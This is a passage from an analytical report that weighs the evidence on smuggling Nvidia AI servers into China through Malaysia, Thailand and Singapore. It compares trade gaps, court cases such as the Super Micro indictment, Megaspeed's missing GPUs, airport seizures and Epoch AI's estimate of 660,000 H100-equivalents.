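The gap is fairly large relative to Malaysia's computer trade. Malaysia imported about $24 billion of computers and parts during the 15 months, estimated as three-quarters of its 2024 imports plus half of its 2025 imports. Taiwan shipped about $10 billion of the same goods by April 2025 and perhaps as much as $4 billion more in May and June.

| Compared with | Amount | Gap as a share |
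|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's imports of computers and parts | about $24 billion | 13% |
| Taiwan's shipments of computers and parts to Malaysia | $10–14 billion | 23–32% |

The second share is more relevant if the goods were Taiwanese AI hardware. Both shares could be too high, because Chinese import values may include a smuggler's markup. Epoch AI puts resale prices at 1.5 to 2 times the original price. Removing a markup of that size would reduce the hardware's value to $1.6–2.1 billion, or 7–9% of Malaysia's imports. However, the low values in China's records give no sign of such a markup.

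The gap's effect on the estimate of what stayed in Malaysia depends on how the goods left the country. That estimate was about $10 billion of hardware for 2024 and 2025, after subtracting all recorded computer exports and ordinary office computers from imports.

| How the goods left | Effect on the $10 billion |
|---|---|
| Entered Malaysia, then left undeclared | Subtract the gap, leaving $6.8 billion |
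| Declared as computer exports to Hong Kong or Singapore | None, already subtracted |
| Crossed Malaysia as transit cargo | None, never in the import total |

If all the servers in the gap left Malaysia undeclared, the remaining hardware would need about 340 MW instead of 500 MW. Malaysia's new AI-ready capacity was between 240 MW and 900 MW. Both figures fall within that range, so the capacity estimate is too imprecise to establish whether the servers in the gap ever reached the data centers.

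The value of diverted servers could be lower or higher than the $3.2 billion gap. Lawful H20 servers sent through Hong Kong could account for much of the gap, and mismatched codes for some of the rest. The gap also leaves out servers that Chinese importers declared as Taiwanese, boards under other codes and illegal exports that Malaysia recorded openly. Grunewald cites a report that one alleged smuggler, Alice Huang, helped move at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than twice the gap, although it's unclear how much of it passed through Malaysia.

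## Weighing indictments, seizures and missing chips

Criminal cases often show who bought a server and which chips it contained, details that customs totals can't provide. Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have charged people over shipments worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Malaysian customs has seized AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. No court has yet tried the largest allegations, and some of the best-known figures come from stock counts or interviews with resellers.

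### What each kind of evidence can establish

A guilty plea is the strongest evidence so far, though it binds only the person who enters it. An indictment is a formal charge based on evidence that the defense hasn't yet challenged in court. A seizure proves where certain machines were, but those machines never reached their buyers, so they don't count toward the amount that got to China.

An inventory shortfall shows only that someone counted fewer machines than they expected from the import records. Shipping records are only as reliable as the shipper's description of the goods. Market reports can show that restricted chips are on sale in China, but rarely how they got there.

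| Evidence | Main example | Amount | Route | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | Contractor in the Super Micro case, October 2026 | No separate amount | Thailand, according to press reports | How much reached China |
| Indictment | Super Micro case, March 2026 | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million diverted | Thailand, according to press reports | The amounts and the other defendants' guilt |
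| Seizure | Kuala Lumpur airport, June and October 2026 | 102 servers, about $25 million | Malaysia, in transit | The final destination |
| Inventory shortfall | Megaspeed, to November 2025 | About 50,000 GPUs, $1.7 billion | Malaysia | Whether the chips left at all |
| Shipping records | C4ADS, 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | Vietnam, India and Malaysia | Whether the contents matched the labels |
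| Market report | Chinese resellers, April–July 2025 | Over $1 billion | Mostly unknown | Actual sales |

### The Super Micro servers and the company in Bangkok

In the largest case, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a Super Micro co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. Many of the servers came from Super Micro's American factories, not its plant in Johor, and traveled through Taiwan.

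According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of the servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. The indictment, as Epoch AI quoted it, also alleges that "most of the servers" went to China. That implies a total between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, but prosecutors gave a specific figure for only those few weeks. Press accounts that say all $2.5 billion of the servers went to China claim more than the prosecutors did.

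People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the buyer, called "Company-1" in the indictment, is the Bangkok firm OBON (Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, 2026). If they are right, the largest alleged diversion in the region went through Thailand and doesn't explain Malaysia's imports. US authorities haven't publicly accused OBON of wrongdoing, and Bloomberg couldn't reach the company for comment.

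OBON's customs records fit its identification as Company-1. Its imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around October 2024, when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 for an audit. They recovered in 2025 and rose steeply in April and May. Thailand's imports of computers and parts in those two months were about $1.4 billion above their usual level, and the $510 million would account for more than a third of that increase.

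A rush to import before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect would not rule out diversion, because smugglers' orders would also have needed a US license after 15 May. Part of the Thai spike may have come from smugglers importing early to beat that deadline.

At 60 MW per $1 billion of servers, OBON would have needed about 150 MW to run the $2.5 billion of servers that Company-1 bought, and the data center it had announced in Bangkok was small. Some of the servers may still have stayed in Thailand. OBON helped create Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, and a person familiar with Siam AI's operations told Bloomberg that OBON was one of its several server suppliers. Siam AI said it was not involved in any smuggling.

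The same people named Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Super Micro or OBON and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. That denial is consistent with the evidence that Alibaba's subsidiary paid for servers in Malaysia, because using chips abroad was generally lawful.

In October 2026 the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea makes it very hard to deny that a scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what the other defendants knew. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager hasn't appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).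 Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

The alleged deception of inspectors is the most worrying part of the case for anyone trying to verify where imported machines are. Prosecutors say the defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses for Super Micro's auditors to see, and later showed some of them to the Commerce Department, with serial numbers attached. So comparing serial numbers with import records is not enough. An inspector needs to see the servers running, or at least see an electricity bill consistent with their power use.

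### Smaller cases with a link to the region

Singapore's largest court case concerns servers that went to Malaysia. After an anonymous tip-off, police found that Singaporean companies had received Dell and Super Micro servers from the United States and exported them to Malaysia. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators were still looking into whether the servers had stayed there, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025).

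Singapore first charged three men with fraud in February 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) describes further charges in July 2026, including money laundering, and names three Aperia Group companies among the accused. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the purchases at more than $390 million, including $250 million from one alleged fraud.

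Singapore has charged the buyers with lying to their suppliers by promising not to pass the servers to unauthorized third parties. Shanmugam said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws". A court could convict the buyers without deciding whether any of the servers reached China, and an acquittal wouldn't prove that the servers are in Malaysia.

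In November 2026 Singapore charged another executive over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each server had eight GPUs, the shipment would total about 7,300 GPUs.

The American cases that went through the region are much smaller. Florida prosecutors said a scheme using a fake real-estate company sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025 (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Law enforcement stopped two further shipments. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips from California through freight companies in Malaysia and Singapore, The Straits Times reported.

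Some alleged schemes failed before any chips were shipped. According to Gerut, three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million, with supposed end users in Thailand, but one company's compliance checks stopped the sale. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says the defendants sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips for shipment to China through Thailand. Their orders are evidence of demand, but the $170 million should not be included in a total for smuggled chips.

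### Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs

The main Malaysian case rests on a gap between the number of GPUs Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia cataloged the servers at the sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, according to the Bloomberg report that Epoch AI quoted. The other 50,000, or 37% of the imports, would be worth about $1.7 billion.

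Several things other than smuggling could explain the difference, and Megaspeed's internal records give a sense of their size:

- Some machines may have been in storage or on their way. Two of Speedmatrix's large orders contained about 18,000 GPUs each. A single such order waiting in a warehouse would explain more than a third of the shortfall.
- Some may have been in another country. The 85 racks planned for Bangkok would hold about 6,100 GPUs.
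- Some may have belonged to customers. Nvidia counted servers that Megaspeed owned, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex had agreed to pay large deposits for hardware. If a customer took ownership, the machines could have been in the same hall and still been left out.
- The import figure may include hardware that crossed the border twice, first as parts and then as a finished server.

These explanations can be tested. If most of the 50,000 chips are running in Malaysia, they need about 100 MW of power, and a utility should be able to detect that demand. Storage is a weaker explanation now than it was in late 2025.

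Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company says it takes its export-control obligations "extremely seriously". A published list of its machines, with locations outsiders could check, would be the best evidence of whether any were diverted.

According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after US investigators asked for its sales records. American and Singaporean officials also inspected Megaspeed that June, but the statement doesn't give the result. Speedmatrix nevertheless ordered $804 million of Nvidia racks in July, so the listing may not have stopped purchases through other server makers. But the racks may never have been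 delivered.

Speaking about smuggling in general, an Nvidia spokesperson told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support may discourage buyers of complicated racks more than buyers of ordinary eight-chip servers.

The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but has announced no charges. In November 2026, the Commerce Department blacklisted the company, barring it from buying US-controlled chips without a license (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The reason was suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026). A listing is an administrative decision that requires no trial, so it reflects the government's suspicion but adds no proof that the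 50,000 chips left Malaysia.

Authorities in the region have been just as cautious. Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations, and is examining whether servers exported to Malaysia were sent on elsewhere, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Malaysian police have been investigating alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, but the minister responsible for them declined to say whether they had found evidence, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026).

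Malaysia's trade ministry says it never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and that the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry added that Malaysia doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral controls. The strongest case under Malaysian law would probably concern false customs declarations at any time or exports without a permit after July 2025. Exporting a server earlier with accurate paperwork might have broken only American law.

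Megaspeed's ownership also matters. C4ADS (2026) found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. If the company's ultimate parent is Chinese, Megaspeed would have needed a US license for its controlled chips even if all of them were still in Johor. The violation could then involve many more chips than the missing ones.

### The airport seizures

The 72 servers that customs officers found at Kuala Lumpur's airport on 5 June 2026 were worth RM52.9 million (about $13 million). The 30 they found on 15 October were worth about RM50 million ($12.2 million). The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, more than twice as much as the June ones. They probably contained newer chips, though customs may also have valued them differently.

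Customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June, according to Fortune. Officials said both shipments were bound for another Asian country but didn't name it. In each case, they called in the Malaysian company that had handled the shipment to help with the investigation. It is only a reasonable guess that the machines were going to China, though what they were and how much they were worth are fairly certain.

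Both shipments were transit cargo in the airport's free trade zone, so they probably never entered Malaysia's import statistics and can't explain changes in recorded imports.

The seizures also can't show how many other shipments got through. The 102 servers might be nearly everything that came through the airport or a tiny part of it, and customs has published nothing that would help estimate the share it catches.

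### Shipping records and Chinese purchase contracts

Researchers can sometimes trace chips without police help. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade data took place from 2023 to 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million, roughly half the value of the two airport seizures.

A careful smuggler doesn't name restricted chips in the paperwork, so these shipments cover only traders who were careless or didn't think they had anything to hide. The shipments are the best published evidence of a route through Vietnam, though C4ADS's summary gives only a combined total for Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

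Chinese procurement contracts confirm that restricted chips reach users in China. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. One state institute bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. But an A100 sold in 2025 might have entered China legally before the October 2022 restrictions, and the contracts don't show whether any of the chips came through Southeast Asia.

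### From the cases to 660,000 H100-equivalents

These are only the cases that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI modeled smuggling into China by every route through the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing power), with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

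The model approaches the total from two sides. One side starts with diversion cases, mostly from indictments and news investigations:

*smuggled total = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light*

The alleged diversions add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together 89% of the total. The dozen or so other cases include 1,776 H100s sold by Hao Global, which Epoch AI believes, based on a plea deal, reached China. The Singaporean cases contribute about 15,600 chips, a figure apparently calculated by dividing $390 million by $25,000 a chip.

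Epoch AI then reduces the alleged quantities, assuming that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It applies a further discount, with a median of 20%, for false or exaggerated reports. Finally, it divides the result by the estimated share of smuggled chips that is detected, which has a median of about 25%.

Putting the middle of each range into the formula gives about 610,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own median for this side is 530,000, because its computer model draws thousands of random values from the ranges instead of using the midpoints. The simple version is close enough to show which assumptions matter:

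| Share of smuggling detected | None of Megaspeed's missing chips in China | Half of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,090,000 | 1,530,000 | 1,970,000 |
| 25% | 430,000 | 610,000 | 790,000 |
| 60% | 180,000 | 260,000 | 330,000 |
| 80% | 140,000 | 190,000 | 250,000 |

Knowing everything about Megaspeed would change the estimate by less than a factor of two, but the detection rate can change it by a factor of eight, and nobody has measured that rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI bases its figure partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It gives its 90% range as 10–80% in one place and 10–60% in another.

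A single detection rate for all cases is also questionable, since large schemes are presumably easier to notice than small ones. At a 25% rate, the undetected portion of the middle column would be about 460,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the entire Super Micro case. That would require several more schemes of that size or a vast number of small ones. Epoch AI argues for a fairly high rate on the grounds that catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments.

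Large cases keep turning up, however. In early October 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reported. If those shipments took place before 2026, they are among those that Epoch AI's list of cases had missed as of April.

The model's other estimate starts with the market in China and multiplies the number of resellers by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes that 38–150 resellers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 resellers and 1,600 chips each, give about 120,000 chips. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25, which confirms that resellers exist, but most of those 25 gave no reliable sales figures. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers obtained without a reseller. The resulting median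 is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the estimates from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging makes the combined range narrower than either side's range and puts its lower end, 290,000, above the lower end of both. If both estimates are wrong for the same reason, such as journalists exaggerating the trade, the true uncertainty is larger than the published range.

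### Whether other estimates confirm it

The best-known earlier estimate came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They put smuggling at about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk later projected the CNAS figure into 2025. Epoch AI set the three side by side:

| Median estimate | CNAS, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2025 | Epoch AI, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
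|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 216,000 | 169,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 312,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took the reseller side of its model largely from CNAS. The estimates in H100-equivalents differ more because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved newer, faster chips.

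The CNAS figure covers every kind of smuggler, so it can't be used as an estimate for cloud companies that redirect chips. The allegations in Epoch AI's list are more useful for that. Megaspeed and Aperia, which both had cloud businesses, account for about 60,000 of the 157,000 alleged chips, and adding OBON, which planned a cloud service, would bring the total to 140,000. Nearly all the alleged volume therefore involves buyers who had, or could claim to have, their own data center. Even when a company has a real data center, the machines it imports may not be installed there.

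### What the Chinese price shows

The price of restricted chips in China roughly indicates how scarce they are. In early December 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $3 million there, more than double the US price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). Ten days earlier, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price, according to Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026).

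These ratios imply American prices of up to $1.5 million in the first case and $570,000–680,000 in the second. They may be based on different American offers, such as a list price and the price for quick delivery. Either way, the markup was larger than the 1.5 to 2 times that Epoch AI reported for earlier years.

Part of the increase came before the November 2026 rule took effect. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had already reported a black-market price of $2.8 million on 9 November. Downing called the machine a rack, but a full rack with 72 of these chips cost Speedmatrix $3.2 million in 2025, so the price was probably for an eight-chip server.

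High prices suggest that smugglers couldn't keep up with demand in late 2026. The American prosecutions may have cut supply, or Chinese companies may have bid more because they expected to lose access to rented chips abroad. The price alone isn't enough to distinguish between these causes or determine how many servers changed hands, and it is weak evidence about 2024 and 2025, when Malaysia's and Thailand's imports grew.

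The price shows how strong the incentive to smuggle has become. Selling one server to China instead of the United States could bring in an extra $1.5–2.8 million. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) describes thousands of B300s reportedly going on sale after the rule came out. Some may have come from data centers abroad that had lost their Chinese customers, but no one has published evidence of their origin.

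### Which cases may count the same chips

Adding up the reported amounts would produce an impressive total, but several of them probably overlap.

| First figure | Second figure | Reason to suspect an overlap |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million of Super Micro servers, April–May 2025 | Over $1 billion of chips on sale in China, April–July 2025 | Same months, and resellers offered many Super Micro machines |
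| US indictment in the Super Micro case | Taiwan's indictment of nine people, August 2026 | Same manufacturer |
| Megaspeed's shortfall, $1.7 billion | Trade gap between Malaysia and China, $3.2 billion | Same country, partly the same months |
| Aperia servers, $250 million | 917 servers in Singapore's November 2026 case | Similar value at about $270,000 a server |
| C4ADS's shipments | Consignments sent toward Chengdu in early 2025 | Both come from trade records that named the chips |

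In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors accuse two Super Micro employees and an Nvidia manager of helping to forge documents for illegal exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026). The case may well concern some of the servers in the American indictment. The match between Aperia and the 917 servers rests only on an assumed price and could be a coincidence.

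Megaspeed and Company-1, however, appear to be different companies with different suppliers, so it is reasonable to add their chips together. Epoch AI avoids the first overlap in the table by averaging its diversion and resale estimates instead of adding them.

The $2.5 billion from Super Micro, Megaspeed's $1.7 billion, the resellers' $1 billion and the $3.2 billion trade gap add up to $8.4 billion, but that total may count some chips twice. If the resellers' chips were all from the Super Micro case and Megaspeed's missing chips were all part of the trade gap, the total would be $5.7 billion. Both totals assume that every allegation is true and that the entire trade gap is smuggling.
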